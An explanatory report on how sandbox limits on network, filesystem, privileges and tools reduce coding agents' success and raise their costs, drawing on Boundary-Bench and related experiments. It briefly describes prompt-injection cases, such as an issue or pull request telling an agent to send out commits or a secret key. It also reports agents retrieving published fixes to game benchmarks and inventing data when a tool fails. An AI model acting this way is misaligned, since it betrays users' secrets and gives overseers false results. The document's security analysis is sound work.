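# What Restrictive Sandboxes Cost Coding Agents in Usefulness

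## What a sandbox restricts and how its cost is counted

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands, over many steps, to finish a software task. Developers often run such agents inside a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, network addresses, privileges and resources a process can use. These limits protect the machine and its data, but they also hinder ordinary work, because fixing software often means downloading packages or writing to system directories, and a sandbox may block both.

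Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a Python program that reads dates from spreadsheets. The agent finds a likely cause in the source file and runs the tests, but they stop at once because the machine lacks a package for opening spreadsheets. The agent runs `pip install openpyxl`, which retries a few times and then fails with a "403 Forbidden" error. The agent now has to work out what went wrong, and each further attempt uses more time and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

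A coding agent's model only produces text. A second program, the harness, offers the model tools, runs the commands the model writes and returns their output. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are harnesses. The operating system applies the sandbox to the commands as they run, whatever they were meant to do. The restrictions a sandbox enforces are its policy. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested agents under increasingly strict policies, treating each model and its harness as one unit, called a bundle. Every program an agent started inherited the limits, so an agent could not escape them by launching another program.

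Developers have several reasons to accept such limits. An unrestricted agent has all the rights of the person who started it, so it can delete the wrong directory by mistake. It can also follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads, which is known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to the network settings of Codex, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to fix a GitHub issue, where the issue text contains an instruction to run a script that sends the latest commit to an outside server. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a pull request that changes the project's instructions for agents so that the agent uploads a secret key, and says this has already happened. GitHub also cites leaks of code and secrets as the reason for the firewall around its Copilot agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*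 (2025) argues that a sandbox must limit both files and network access, because an agent with an open network can send out login keys, and one with an open filesystem can break out of the sandbox and regain the network.

### The limits and the errors they produce

A network limit is usually an egress allowlist, a list of the only internet domains that a sandboxed process may contact. Davidovich and colleagues used a list of 205 domains, adapted from Anthropic's default for Claude Code on the web. It includes pypi.org, the main source of Python packages, so the installer in the example would have worked. It leaves out huggingface.co, where many developers keep models and datasets. A proxy, a relay program that the agent cannot reconfigure, checks each request and returns a bare HTTP 403, the web's code for a forbidden request, if the domain is not on the list. Attempts to connect without the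 proxy fail with a "connection refused" error. In Codex cloud, the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, users can also limit the type of request, for instance by letting the agent fetch pages but blocking the POST requests that would send data out.

A tool can fail even when its destination is on the list if it ignores the settings that direct traffic to the proxy, as many database clients do. Anthropic says such a tool fails in Claude Code's sandbox with "Network is unreachable" or a name-lookup error on Linux, and with "Operation not permitted" or "Could not resolve host" on macOS.

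Filesystem limits mostly restrict writing. Davidovich and colleagues made `/usr`, `/etc` and the other system directories read-only, and left the workspace, some temporary directories and the harness's caches writable. A write anywhere else fails with the code EROFS, which programs print as "Read-only file system". Their policy still allowed reading. Some developers also block reading to protect keys and passwords. A program that looks for a hidden file may then print that the file does not exist.

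Privilege limits take away administrator rights (root on Linux), which are normally needed to install system packages. In the same experiments, the restricted agents ran as an ordinary user and could not become root through `sudo`. The strictest policy also removed the narrower powers that Linux can grant to single programs. Under that policy, mounting a disk or changing a firewall rule fails with EPERM ("Operation not permitted").

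The harness can also limit the agent by withholding tools or refusing some uses of them. *AOrchestra* (2026), a system in which one agent creates others and assigns them parts of a task, disallows shell commands that delete files, change permissions or seek higher privileges, and allows web access only through its own tools. The harness's designers choose the wording of the refusals the model sees, whereas if a program is missing from the machine, the shell prints "command not found".

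Sandboxes also limit memory and time, although developers may set these limits to control costs rather than for security. When a process exceeds its container's memory limit, the Linux kernel kills it, and the shell may print only "Killed". *AOrchestra* stops a piece of code after 10 seconds by default. It allows 300 seconds for the tests in SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, and a slow test suite that hits this limit looks much like one that has hung. Time limits also worsen the effects of other restrictions. An agent that cannot download a prebuilt program may be able to build it from source, but the build takes time it needs for the task.

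### Why a denial can look like a fault

An agent often cannot tell from an error whether a policy or an ordinary fault caused it. A 403 may mean that a web page needs a login, a read-only error may mean that Linux has switched a damaged disk to read-only, and "Network is unreachable" may mean a broken connection. Davidovich and colleagues told the agents nothing about the policy, so the agents could infer it only from messages like these.

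Matters get worse when another program stands between the sandbox and the agent, because that program describes the failure in its own terms. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a catalogue from an open-source project, collects such cases from work with Claude Code:

- The sandbox blocks the channel to the program that holds a developer's signing key, and the signing tool then prints that the private key is missing.
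- A test starts a small local server, the sandbox interferes, and the test framework prints "Address already in use" when nothing is using the address.
- A command that lists the virtual machines for running containers prints an empty table while one is running, because the sandbox hides the directory where the records are.

The last case produces no error. Similarly, Anthropic notes that the test runner jest can hang in Claude Code's sandbox because a helper program that watches files for changes does not work there.

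A failure that looks like a sandbox block can also have another cause. In a forum thread called *Codex internet access not working*, users had turned on internet access for Codex cloud, but their code still failed with a "network unreachable" error. One reply attributed this to Node, the JavaScript runtime, which has to be configured to send requests through the proxy. If that is right, the policy allowed the connection, but the request didn't go through the proxy.

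The sensible response to a failure depends on its cause. Retrying makes sense after a temporary fault, but a blocked action, meaning an operation that the sandbox denied, will keep failing for as long as the policy stands. The agent can then look for a workaround, a different route to the same goal that stays within the policy, such as building a tool from source in the workspace. It can also make an escalation request, which asks for permission to run a command with more access than the sandbox gives it, or stop and explain the problem to the user.

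Some harnesses help the agent recognise failures caused by the sandbox. Claude Code adds the name of a denied host to the command's result. Apache Magpie runs a script after each command that compares the output with a catalogue of errors and prints a hint beside any match. One open-source harness warns the model, in a prompt file headed *Sandbox*, that "Operation not permitted" may come from the sandbox. Experiments on agents without this information may therefore overstate how much the same policy reduces usefulness in a harness that labels its denials.

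### What three products restrict by default

The products differ considerably in what they block by default. The table lists these defaults for Codex cloud as of May 2026, the sandboxed shell in Claude Code as of October 2026, and Zed's agent as of August 2026.

| | Codex cloud | Claude Code's sandboxed shell | Zed's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active without user action | Yes | No, the user turns it on | Yes, since version 1.14 |
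| Network | Open during setup, off once the agent starts | No domains allowed at first | Blocked |
| Writing | Inside the task's container | Working directory and a temporary directory | Project directories and a temporary location, except Git's records |
| Reading | Inside the task's container | Almost the whole computer | Most of the filesystem |
| How to get more access | The user changes the environment's settings | The user answers a prompt for each new domain, or approves a retry outside the sandbox | The user approves a request that includes a reason |

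Each would handle the missing spreadsheet package differently. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says that a Codex cloud task starts by creating a container and copying in the code. It then runs a setup script with internet access and applies the user's network setting before the agent takes over. The agent won't have the package unless the developer listed it in the setup script, and its own attempt to install it will fail. In Claude Code, the user is asked for permission when the installer first tries to reach pypi.org, and approval lasts for the session. In Zed, the agent requests network access and gives a reason, and the user can grant it for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently.

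Smaller differences can decide whether a routine step works. Zed's *Sandboxing* lists the whole `.git` directory, where Git keeps a project's history, as write-protected, and no approval can change that for a command running in the sandbox. Every commit writes to this directory, so an agent must run commits outside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only certain files in the directory, so ordinary commits work.

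A "sandboxed" agent may also be less restricted than the word suggests. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, while its built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Zed may do the same on Linux, with a warning. Defaults can also differ between versions of one company's product. OpenAI says the local version of Codex lets the agent write in its workspace and keeps the network off unless the user enables it, with no open setup phase like the cloud version's.

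### Two formulas and a count of interruptions

The usefulness cost of a sandbox is the loss in task success and the rise in money, time and human attention that its restrictions cause, measured against a stated baseline. Davidovich and colleagues compute two parts of it for each bundle:

*Change in success rate (percentage points) = success rate under the policy − success rate under the baseline*

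*Change in cost (%) = 100 × (mean cost per task under the policy − mean cost per task under the baseline) ÷ mean cost per task under the baseline*

The success rate is the percentage of trials, across all tasks and repetitions, that pass the verifier, the test script that checks whether the agent solved the task. The first formula subtracts the baseline, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as −8 points, even though the agent has lost a tenth of its successes. The second formula divides by the baseline because the bundles' dollar costs differ too widely for a raw difference to be informative.

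The mean cost per task also includes money spent on failed attempts. If the mean cost in the case just given rises from $1.00 to $1.20, the formula gives +20%, but the cost per solved task rises from $1.25 to about $1.67, an increase of a third. Both numbers matter to a buyer who cares about finished work.

Neither formula counts the user's time. Davidovich and colleagues ran the agents unattended, so nobody could answer an escalation request. In daily use somebody often can, and that person's time should be counted as a third component, measured by the number of interruptions per task or, better, the minutes spent on them. If the user patiently answers each request, the agent may lose no tasks to the sandbox but still take up much of the user's afternoon.

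### The choice of baseline

Davidovich and colleagues compare each policy with an open baseline, in which the agent has administrator rights, full network access and a writable filesystem. Every bundle they tested succeeded less often under the strictest policy than under this baseline. But many developers never give an agent such open access. Claude Code by default asks for permission before it changes files or runs most commands. Anthropic introduced its sandbox to replace those prompts, and reported 84% fewer of them in its own use. Zed likewise presents its sandbox as a middle option between approving each action by hand and what users call "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without approval.

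An invented example shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose a developer spends 10 seconds on each prompt and approves them all.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Model cost per task | Prompts per task | Developer's time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 80% | $1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval of every command | 80% | $1.00 | 30 | 5 minutes |
| Sandbox with escalation requests | 76% | $1.10 | 3 | 30 seconds |

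The sandbox does worse than full access on every measure: its success rate is 4 points lower, it costs 10% more, and it interrupts the developer three times instead of never. It has the same disadvantages in success rate and money compared with approval of every command, but it saves the developer four and a half minutes per task. If the developer's time is worth $1 a minute, a task costs $1.00 with full access, $6.00 with constant approval and $1.60 in the sandbox. The sandbox's usefulness cost in money is therefore 60 cents relative to full access and minus $4.40 relative to constant approval.

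The sandbox saves $4.40 per task but loses four tasks in every hundred, so it is better than constant approval only if each solved task is worth less than $110. The example makes constant approval look better than it is in one respect, since a developer who says yes to everything spends five minutes a task for very little protection. Anthropic calls this habit "approval fatigue" and gives it as a reason for moving to sandboxes.

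## Experiments that tighten a whole security policy

The most direct way to measure how much a sandbox reduces agents' usefulness is to give the same agents the same tasks under progressively tighter policies. Davidovich and colleagues did this in August 2026 with twelve bundles and three levels of restriction, using their test framework, Boundary-Bench. Under the strictest policy, the success rate fell by about 14 percentage points on average, and every bundle spent more money than under the open baseline. Close to half of the lost success came from seven tasks that were impossible under that policy, and most of the rest came from tasks whose standard solution no longer worked in the sandbox.

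### How the experiment worked

The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents, such as compiling old software, training a small model or setting up a web server. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each Terminal-Bench task consists of a written instruction, a container to work in, a verifier and a worked solution. Version 2.1 is a corrected edition. According to Snorkel AI, it changed 28 tasks, eight of them because time, memory or processor limits were too tight for even valid approaches to finish reliably.

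Most models ran in their own company's harness: four from Anthropic in Claude Code, three from OpenAI in Codex, and xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build. The other four (Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7 Max and MiniMax M3) ran in Terminus-2, a harness that comes with the benchmark. Each bundle attempted each task three times under each policy, for a total of 9,612 runs. A run ended when the harness stopped or the task's time limit expired, and the verifier then checked whatever the agent left.

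The three policies build on each other, starting with the open baseline. The "non-root" policy removes administrator rights and changes almost nothing else. The strictest policy adds the allowlist, the read-only system directories and tighter limits on privileges.

The authors call the strictest policy "NIST-derived high" because they took its ideas from a US government catalogue of security controls. They don't claim that the policy complies with the catalogue.

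Before each run, the researchers used a set of probes to attempt the forbidden operations, try some ways around the limits, and check that permitted operations still worked. If a probe gave the wrong result, they replaced the sandbox. This kept failures caused by a badly configured sandbox from being counted against the agent.

The worked solutions for 36 of the 89 tasks download something, from 30 domains in total. The allowlist has 205 domains but includes only nine of those 30. The researchers deliberately left out the other 21 to avoid tailoring the policy to the benchmark. The network limit on its own still made only one task impossible, because in every other case an allowed host carried an equivalent. For example, the list omits CRAN, the main source of packages for the statistics language R, but includes conda-forge, which has the same packages.

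### Success and cost for each bundle

The table gives the results for five contrasting bundles. Costs are for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

| Bundle | Success, open baseline | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Cost, open baseline | Cost, strictest | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 | +29.2% |
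| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 | +21.4% |
| Kimi K3 in Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $24.93 | $36.62 | +46.9% |

Grok 4.5 had the smallest loss of success among the twelve bundles, 7.1 points, but by far the largest increase in cost. The median cost increase was about 32%, and no bundle other than Grok 4.5 exceeded 47%. Sonnet 5 lost the most success, 18.3 points, with a fairly modest increase in cost. Luna lost almost as much, 18.0 points, and had the smallest increase in cost.

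Cost per solved task combines the two measures. For Grok 4.5 and Sonnet 5 it works out as follows:

- **Grok 4.5, open baseline:** 82.0% of 89 tasks is 73.0 solved, and $46.20 ÷ 73.0 = $0.63.
- **Grok 4.5, strictest policy:** 74.9% of 89 is 66.7 solved, and $123.49 ÷ 66.7 = $1.85.
- **Sonnet 5, open baseline:** 73.4% of 89 is 65.3 solved, and $113.89 ÷ 65.3 = $1.74.
- **Sonnet 5, strictest policy:** 55.1% of 89 is 49.0 solved, and $138.21 ÷ 49.0 = $2.82.

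The cost per solved task rose 193% with Grok 4.5 and 62% with Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5 was still cheaper because it started from a much lower cost.

The policy can also change which bundle is the better value. Under the open baseline, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar success rates and similar costs per solved task ($0.63 and $0.61). Under the strictest policy, their success rates were still almost equal, but a solved task cost $1.85 with Grok 4.5 and $0.89 with Sol. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 5 grew from 1.5 points under the baseline to 8.2 points under the strictest policy.

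### Losing administrator rights does most of the damage

Davidovich and colleagues do not report averages across all 89 tasks for the twelve bundles, but these can be calculated from their results table. The mean success rate is 73.7% under the open baseline, 61.4% without administrator rights and 59.4% under the strictest policy. Removing administrator rights thus lowers the success rate by about 12 points, and the strictest policy's additional restrictions together lower it by another two.

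Individual bundles follow the same pattern. Each lost 9.0 to 15.3 points when the researchers removed its administrator rights. When they then added the remaining limits, eight bundles lost another 1.9 to 5.6 points and the other four gained 0.4 to 1.9 points. Gains that small are probably due to chance.

This result does not show that the other limits do little harm on their own, because the limits overlap. An ordinary Linux user normally cannot write to `/usr` or `/etc`, so making those directories read-only after removing root breaks little that still worked. If the researchers had made the directories read-only first, the filesystem limit would probably have appeared to cause most of the harm. The researchers do not attribute the effect of the last step to any single limit.

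The last step, by contrast, introduced the network limit. Its effect was probably small because the long list of allowed domains covers the main package sources for most programming languages, so an agent could usually find a substitute for a blocked source. An agent with no network access can't do this, so developers whose sandbox starts with no allowed domains, as Claude Code's does, may well lose more than two points.

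To find out how much each limit reduces an agent's usefulness, the researchers would have to test the limits one at a time. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests permissions this way, removing one of those requested in a project's instructions for agents and checking whether the agent's work still passes the tests. The procedure is meant to catch requests for more access than a task needs, but it could also measure the effect of each limit in Boundary-Bench separately.

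### Tasks that the policy makes impossible

An agent may fail a task under a strict policy because it missed a solution or because none exists. To tell these cases apart, the researchers looked for a solvability witness for each task, which is a worked solution that still passes the verifier under the strictest policy. They first replayed the benchmark's own solution. If it failed, they tried to write another that used only permitted operations, for instance by unpacking software into the workspace instead of installing it system-wide.

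The original solution still worked for 50 tasks. It failed for another 32, but the researchers found a different one for each. Filesystem and privilege limits, which they counted as a single cause, broke 15 of the 32 original solutions. The network limit alone broke six, and 11 ran into both. Some of these tasks also needed a corrected verifier, because the original one looked for the result only in a place where the agent could not put it.

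The remaining seven tasks are blocked by design, since their own instructions require something that the policy forbids:

- `build-pmars` and `build-pov-ray` ask for a program in `/usr/local/bin`, which is read-only.
- `build-cython-ext` and `kv-store-grpc` ask for Python packages in the system-wide installation.
- `nginx-request-logging` and `mailman` ask for settings or logs under `/etc` and `/var`.
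- `count-dataset-tokens` needs a file that only Hugging Face's own servers provide, and the allowlist leaves them out.

These seven tasks are fairly easy without restrictions. The bundles solved about 88% of them under the open baseline, as implied by the difference between the results for all 89 tasks and those for the 82 that have a witness.

In the same comparison, an average bundle solved almost 13 fewer tasks per pass through the benchmark under the strictest policy than under the baseline. The policy blocked between five and six of these by design. One was a task that the agent had completed but the original verifier did not accept. The other six, the only ones that reflect on the agents' skill, were tasks that the agent could have completed under the policy but did not. In daily use, a developer could often make a blocked task possible by approving a single write outside the workspace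 or telling the agent to put the program somewhere else.

The seven blocked tasks also account for 60% of Grok 4.5's extra spending under the strictest policy. Subtracting the cost of the 82 solvable tasks from the cost of all 89 gives about $1.28 for the blocked tasks under the open baseline and $47.85 under the strictest policy. On the solvable tasks, Grok 4.5's cost rose by 68%, from $44.92 to $75.64, still the largest rise of any bundle, while its success rate fell by only 2.4 points. Luna's spending on the blocked tasks rose only from $0.74 to $1.78. A per-task spending cap would therefore have saved a lot of money with Grok 4.5 but very little with Luna.

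It might also have helped if the proxy had explained its refusals instead of returning a bare 403. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy for agent-training sandboxes that includes the reason with the 403, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether an explanation would make agents give up sooner on tasks the policy rules out.

### Which tasks lose the most

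Replaying the benchmark's own solutions also predicted where the losses would occur. The table compares the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked under the policy with the 32 that needed a new one.

| | Original solution still works (50 tasks) | New solution needed (32 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Success, open baseline | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Success, strictest policy | 71.8% | 54.5% |
| Cost relative to baseline, non-root | 1.18 times | 1.75 times |
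| Cost relative to baseline, strictest policy | 1.14 times | 2.59 times |

The 32 tasks and the other group had nearly the same success rate under the open baseline, so the 32 were not simply harder. Under the strictest policy, their success rate fell by 15.8 points, while the other group's fell by 2.0, which the authors could not distinguish from chance. The 32 tasks accounted for more than four-fifths of the additional failures on solvable tasks. The success rates in the table appear to come from the corrected verifiers, since the totals match only with those. If so, faulty tests do not explain the difference between the groups.

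To calculate the cost figures, the researchers divided the mean cost under the policy by the mean cost under the baseline for each pairing of a bundle with a task, then averaged these ratios with equal weight. A ten-cent task that triples in cost therefore counts as much as a five-dollar task that triples. This is why a figure like 2.59 can occur alongside much smaller increases in most bundles' total bills.

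The researchers also compared successful runs by the same bundle on the same task. On the 32 tasks, these runs took 36% more time and 70% more tokens under the strictest policy than under the baseline. On the other 50 tasks, they found no measurable change.

Three attempts per task are too few to show how costs vary, so the researchers also ran Luna in Codex 100 times under each of two policies, the open baseline and the strictest one, on two of the 32 tasks. In `compile-compcert`, the agent builds a C compiler, and in `caffe-cifar-10`, it trains an image classifier with an old software library. Under the strictest policy, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed near 84% on the compiler task but fell from 90% to 29% on the classifier task. Nearly all of the extra money went on workarounds, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so a workaround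 can be expensive whether or not it succeeds.

Replaying a solution is a cheap way to test a policy before any agent runs under it, because it uses no model tokens. Ordinary projects don't come with worked solutions, but a team could run its own installation and test scripts in the sandbox and see which ones break. To test a network policy, a team could use a proxy like the one in *Avalon-M1*, which has an audit mode that records what the policy would refuse without refusing it. The team could let agents work normally for a while and then read the log.

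### Swapping the harnesses

Each model ran in only one harness, so the main results cannot show whether a bundle's reaction to the policy comes from the model or the harness. Davidovich and colleagues therefore ran the models with the largest and smallest cost increases, Grok 4.5 and Luna, in each other's harnesses.

| Bundle | Success, open baseline | Success, strictest | Cost, open baseline | Cost, strictest |
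|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| Grok 4.5 in Codex | 76.8% | 62.9% | $61.69 | $122.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build | 34.5% | 25.5% | $12.85 | $10.26 |

Grok 4.5 was expensive under the strictest policy in both harnesses, so its high spending seems to come from the model. In Codex it lost 13.9 points, a typical loss compared with the other bundles and nearly twice its loss in Grok Build, so its resilience in Grok Build does not seem to come from the model.

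Under the policy, Luna's success rate in Grok Build fell 9.0 points from 34.5%, a loss of 26% of its successes and almost the same share as in Codex (25%). This was the only one of the four bundles that became cheaper under the policy, but it solved only about a quarter of its tasks. The unfamiliar harness hurt Luna more than the sandbox did. Moving from Codex to Grok Build under the open baseline lowered its success rate by 37.4 points, about twice the drop caused by the strictest policy in Codex.

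Two models are too few to show how much harnesses matter in general, and swapping harnesses changes the prompts, tools and interface at once. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses, with network access only to the model, and found much smaller differences. The choice of harness changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and by 7.5 points for Inkling. The choice could still affect cost, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. The swaps may have done less harm partly because none of the three harnesses came from a rival model developer.

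### How reliable the results are

The main finding is too large to be due to chance. A bundle's success rate typically varied by about 2 points (one standard deviation) between its three repetitions. The standard error of a difference between two policies is then roughly 2 × √(2/3), or 1.6 points, and even the smallest loss, 7.1 points, is more than four times that. Smaller differences mean little, so Sonnet 5's loss of 18.3 points and Luna's of 18.0 are practically the same, and the paper warns against reading the results as a ranking. The calculation accounts only for variation between repetitions of the same 89 tasks, and a different set of tasks could give a different average.

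The agents were at some disadvantage because they had no user to ask and no description of the policy, and the time limits stayed the same even though workarounds take longer. Some of the additional failures were timeouts, so longer limits would probably have recovered part of the loss. The experiment tested the bundles only at high reasoning effort.

Safety filters run by the model providers interfered with 98 runs. The authors estimate that the resulting failures lowered each bundle's baseline success rate by at most 2.2 points, and the filters did not intervene more often as the policy became stricter. When Anthropic's filters flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. This happened with 29.9% of requests, so the results for Fable 5 reflect a mixture of two models.

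A larger gap is that the study measures only how much the policies reduce the agents' usefulness. It includes no attacks or accidents, so it cannot show how much safer the strictest policy is than the non-root one. Someone deciding whether to accept the extra two-point drop in success would need to know that.

All four authors work at Accomplish AI, which paid for the experiment. They have published the code, but no replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Newer models have since come out, with Dan and colleagues already testing Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra in October, and Snorkel AI now lists a Terminal-Bench 4.1. Newer models may lose less because they find workarounds more easily, but their higher unrestricted scores alone aren't enough to establish that. In this experiment, Sol and Grok 4.5 had the highest unrestricted scores and small losses, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8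 had similar unrestricted scores and very different scores under the restrictions.

### Stricter networks on other benchmarks

Terminal-Bench probably overstates how much sandboxes hinder everyday programming, because many of its tasks consist of installing or configuring software, which the policies restrict. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) switches the internet off for two versions of SWE-bench but leaves it on for Terminal-Bench 2, on the grounds that the tasks require it.

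The benchmark by Dan and colleagues has 642 tasks in which an agent changes an existing open-source project inside a container prepared for that project. The agent can contact its model and nothing else on the network, a far tighter limit than a list of 205 allowed domains. Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 95.5% and Sonnet 5 93.2%. They give no success rates with an open network, but since no agent can score above 100%, the closed network can have lowered Opus 5's score by at most 0.6 points, Sol's by 4.5 and Sonnet 5's by 6.8. Under the strictest policy in Boundary-Bench, the same models lost 12.3, 9.7 and 18.3 points respectively.

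The comparison is loose because the models ran at a higher effort setting in the tests by Dan and colleagues and may have seen some of the published fixes in training. But the difference fits the results from Terminal-Bench, where performance barely fell on tasks that still had a working solution. Closing the network makes little difference if the container already holds what the agent needs.

*DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents update software documentation without internet access, supports this with a count of blocked requests. The paper examines 683 runs on items for which no agent had produced an acceptable change, where any harm from the missing network should appear. In 73 of these runs, the agent tried to reach the internet, mostly for setup or checking, such as installing a package or running a formatter. The agent sought information that it lacked and needed for a correct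 change in only 10 runs, or 1.5% of the 683.

The closest thing to a second experiment on policy strictness comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares scores for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bugs from public projects. Each combination ran once in a standard harness and once in a strict one, which hid the project's Git history from the agent and limited its network access to package registries. All 18 scored lower in the strict harness, by 0.3 to 9.1 points. On the related SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

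These losses are as large as some of those in Boundary-Bench, but they occur mostly because the strict network stops agents from looking up published fixes for the benchmark bugs. Jain found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. A new bug has no published fix, so the strict network takes away an advantage that agents would not have in real work. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on both benchmarks, which is probably the better guide to how much a registries-only network hurts ordinary bug fixing.

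## Experiments that remove or break a single tool

Removing one of an agent's tools, such as the file editor or web search, usually does much less harm than imposing a whole security policy. In the best-controlled experiment, agents left with only a code-execution tool solved about as many tasks as before, often at lower cost. Losing web access seems to slightly lower success rates on tasks that need outside knowledge, although nobody seems to have cleanly measured the effect of network access alone. A tool that stays available but stops working can do more harm than a missing one, because some agents then invent the data they failed to get.

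### Leaving the agent only code execution

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, gave the same agents the same tasks with three sets of tools:

- **Full tools:** everything the harness offers by default, including a shell and separate tools for editing files.
- **Shell without editing tools:** the shell, plus tools that can only read and search files.
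- **Code execution only:** a single tool that runs Python or shell code and keeps its variables in memory between calls.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They attempted 93 computation tasks, such as processing a dataset or implementing an algorithm, and 100 SWE-bench tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times with each set of tools. The researchers switched off the harnesses' own sandboxes and approval prompts so they could not affect the comparison.

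The table compares code execution only with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper.

| Tasks | Agent | Cheaper alternative | Change in cost | p-value | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | Shell without editing tools | −24.6% | below 0.001 | 0.0 points |
| Computation | Codex | Shell without editing tools | −6.7% | 0.25 | +2.5 points |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | Full tools | +14.4% | 0.12 | −1.7 points |
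| SWE-bench | Codex | Full tools | −19.9% | below 0.001 | +0.3 points |

Only the savings of 24.6% and 19.9% are statistically significant. When limited to code execution, Claude Code was cheaper on 85 of the 93 computation tasks, and Codex was cheaper on 76 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks. The 14.4% increase is much less certain. Claude Code was still cheaper on 44 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks, and a minority of very expensive tasks raised the average.

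None of the differences in success rate is significant, and all are below three percentage points. Depending on the agent and the type of task, between 74% and 95% of tasks had the same outcome in all nine runs. The experiment could still have missed a loss of a percentage point or two.

The researchers corrected the cost figures for whether the opening prompt happened to be cached, because AI companies charge less for text that a model has recently processed and that is still in a cache. Without any allowance for caching, the two significant savings are 24.4% and 17.8%. The cost figures also depend on the agent following instructions, because Codex has no setting that turns off its editing tool and the researchers could only tell the agent not to use it. The agent mostly complied. In an audit of one round of SWE-bench runs, it used the tool four times with code execution only, compared with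 344 times with full tools.

### Why the cost rose in one case and fell in the others

Editing a file takes more text without an editing tool. With the tool, the model supplies the old passage and its replacement. With only code execution, it has to write a script that opens the file, finds the passage, replaces it and saves the result. On SWE-bench, the extra text helped raise Claude Code's output by 39.9%. The increase averaged about 2,650 tokens per task on the half of the tasks with the smaller changes and 6,378 on the half with the larger changes. Computation tasks involve less editing of existing files, which helps explain why Claude Code became cheaper on them.

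Code execution also lets an agent combine several operations in one call. In one SWE-bench run, Codex with full tools used three separate commands for three lookups, while the version with only code execution put all three in one script. On average, the version with only code execution made 17.1 tool calls per run, compared with 22.9 for the version with full tools. The number of calls to the model hardly changed, but the version with only code execution processed 24.8% fewer input tokens.

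Much of that saving probably came from shorter tool results. A harness normally sends the conversation so far with every call to the model, so a long result adds input tokens to every later call. Yang and colleagues describe a run in which a broad keyword search hit Codex's output limit and returned about 40,000 characters. In the matching run with only code execution, a narrower search returned about 1,500. Typical results were about the same length in both conditions, but the longest ones were less than half as long with only code execution.

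Failed runs explain most of the remaining increase for Claude Code. On the 49 SWE-bench tasks that it usually solved with every set of tools, the agent cost 4.1% more with only code execution, rather than 14.4% more. Most of the extra money went to tasks where it usually failed with at least one set. Similarly, failed workarounds in Boundary-Bench cost about as much as successful ones.

Removing tools does not by itself save money. On SWE-bench, Codex cost 4.8% more with the shell but no editing tools than with its full set of tools, a small but statistically significant difference. If a developer only removes the editor, the agent may therefore have the extra work of editing through scripts without the savings from combining operations.

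### The tool-use tax

Even an unused tool has a downside, because the harness includes its description in the prompt. Yang and colleagues call this the "tool-use tax" and express it as an inequality in which a tool is worth offering only if its benefit on the task exceeds the burden of including its description.

Suppose an editing tool's description takes 600 tokens and the agent calls the model 30 times during a task. The model reads 18,000 extra tokens, which cost about 0.36 cents at a cached price of $0.20 per million. If each edit with the tool saves 100 output tokens at $10 per million, it saves 0.1 cents, so the tool saves more than it costs after four edits. On a task with no edits, the tool only adds cost, so removing it would make the agent slightly more useful.

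A tool can also pay for itself by raising the success rate. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives a formal condition for calling a tool, which in money terms amounts to:

*increase in the probability of success × value of a success > extra cost of using the tool*

If web search raises the success rate from 70% to 72% and a solved task is worth $5, search is worth up to 10 cents per task. Removing it costs the developer those 10 cents minus what the searches would have cost.

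The term comes from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, who used it for lost accuracy rather than money. They gave GPT-4.1-mini school mathematics problems with distracting text added and changed one part of the set-up at a time:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tools, ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 90.7% |
| Prompt written in the format for tool calls, but no tools | 86.8% |
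| Calculator available, but returning nothing useful | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 76.6% |

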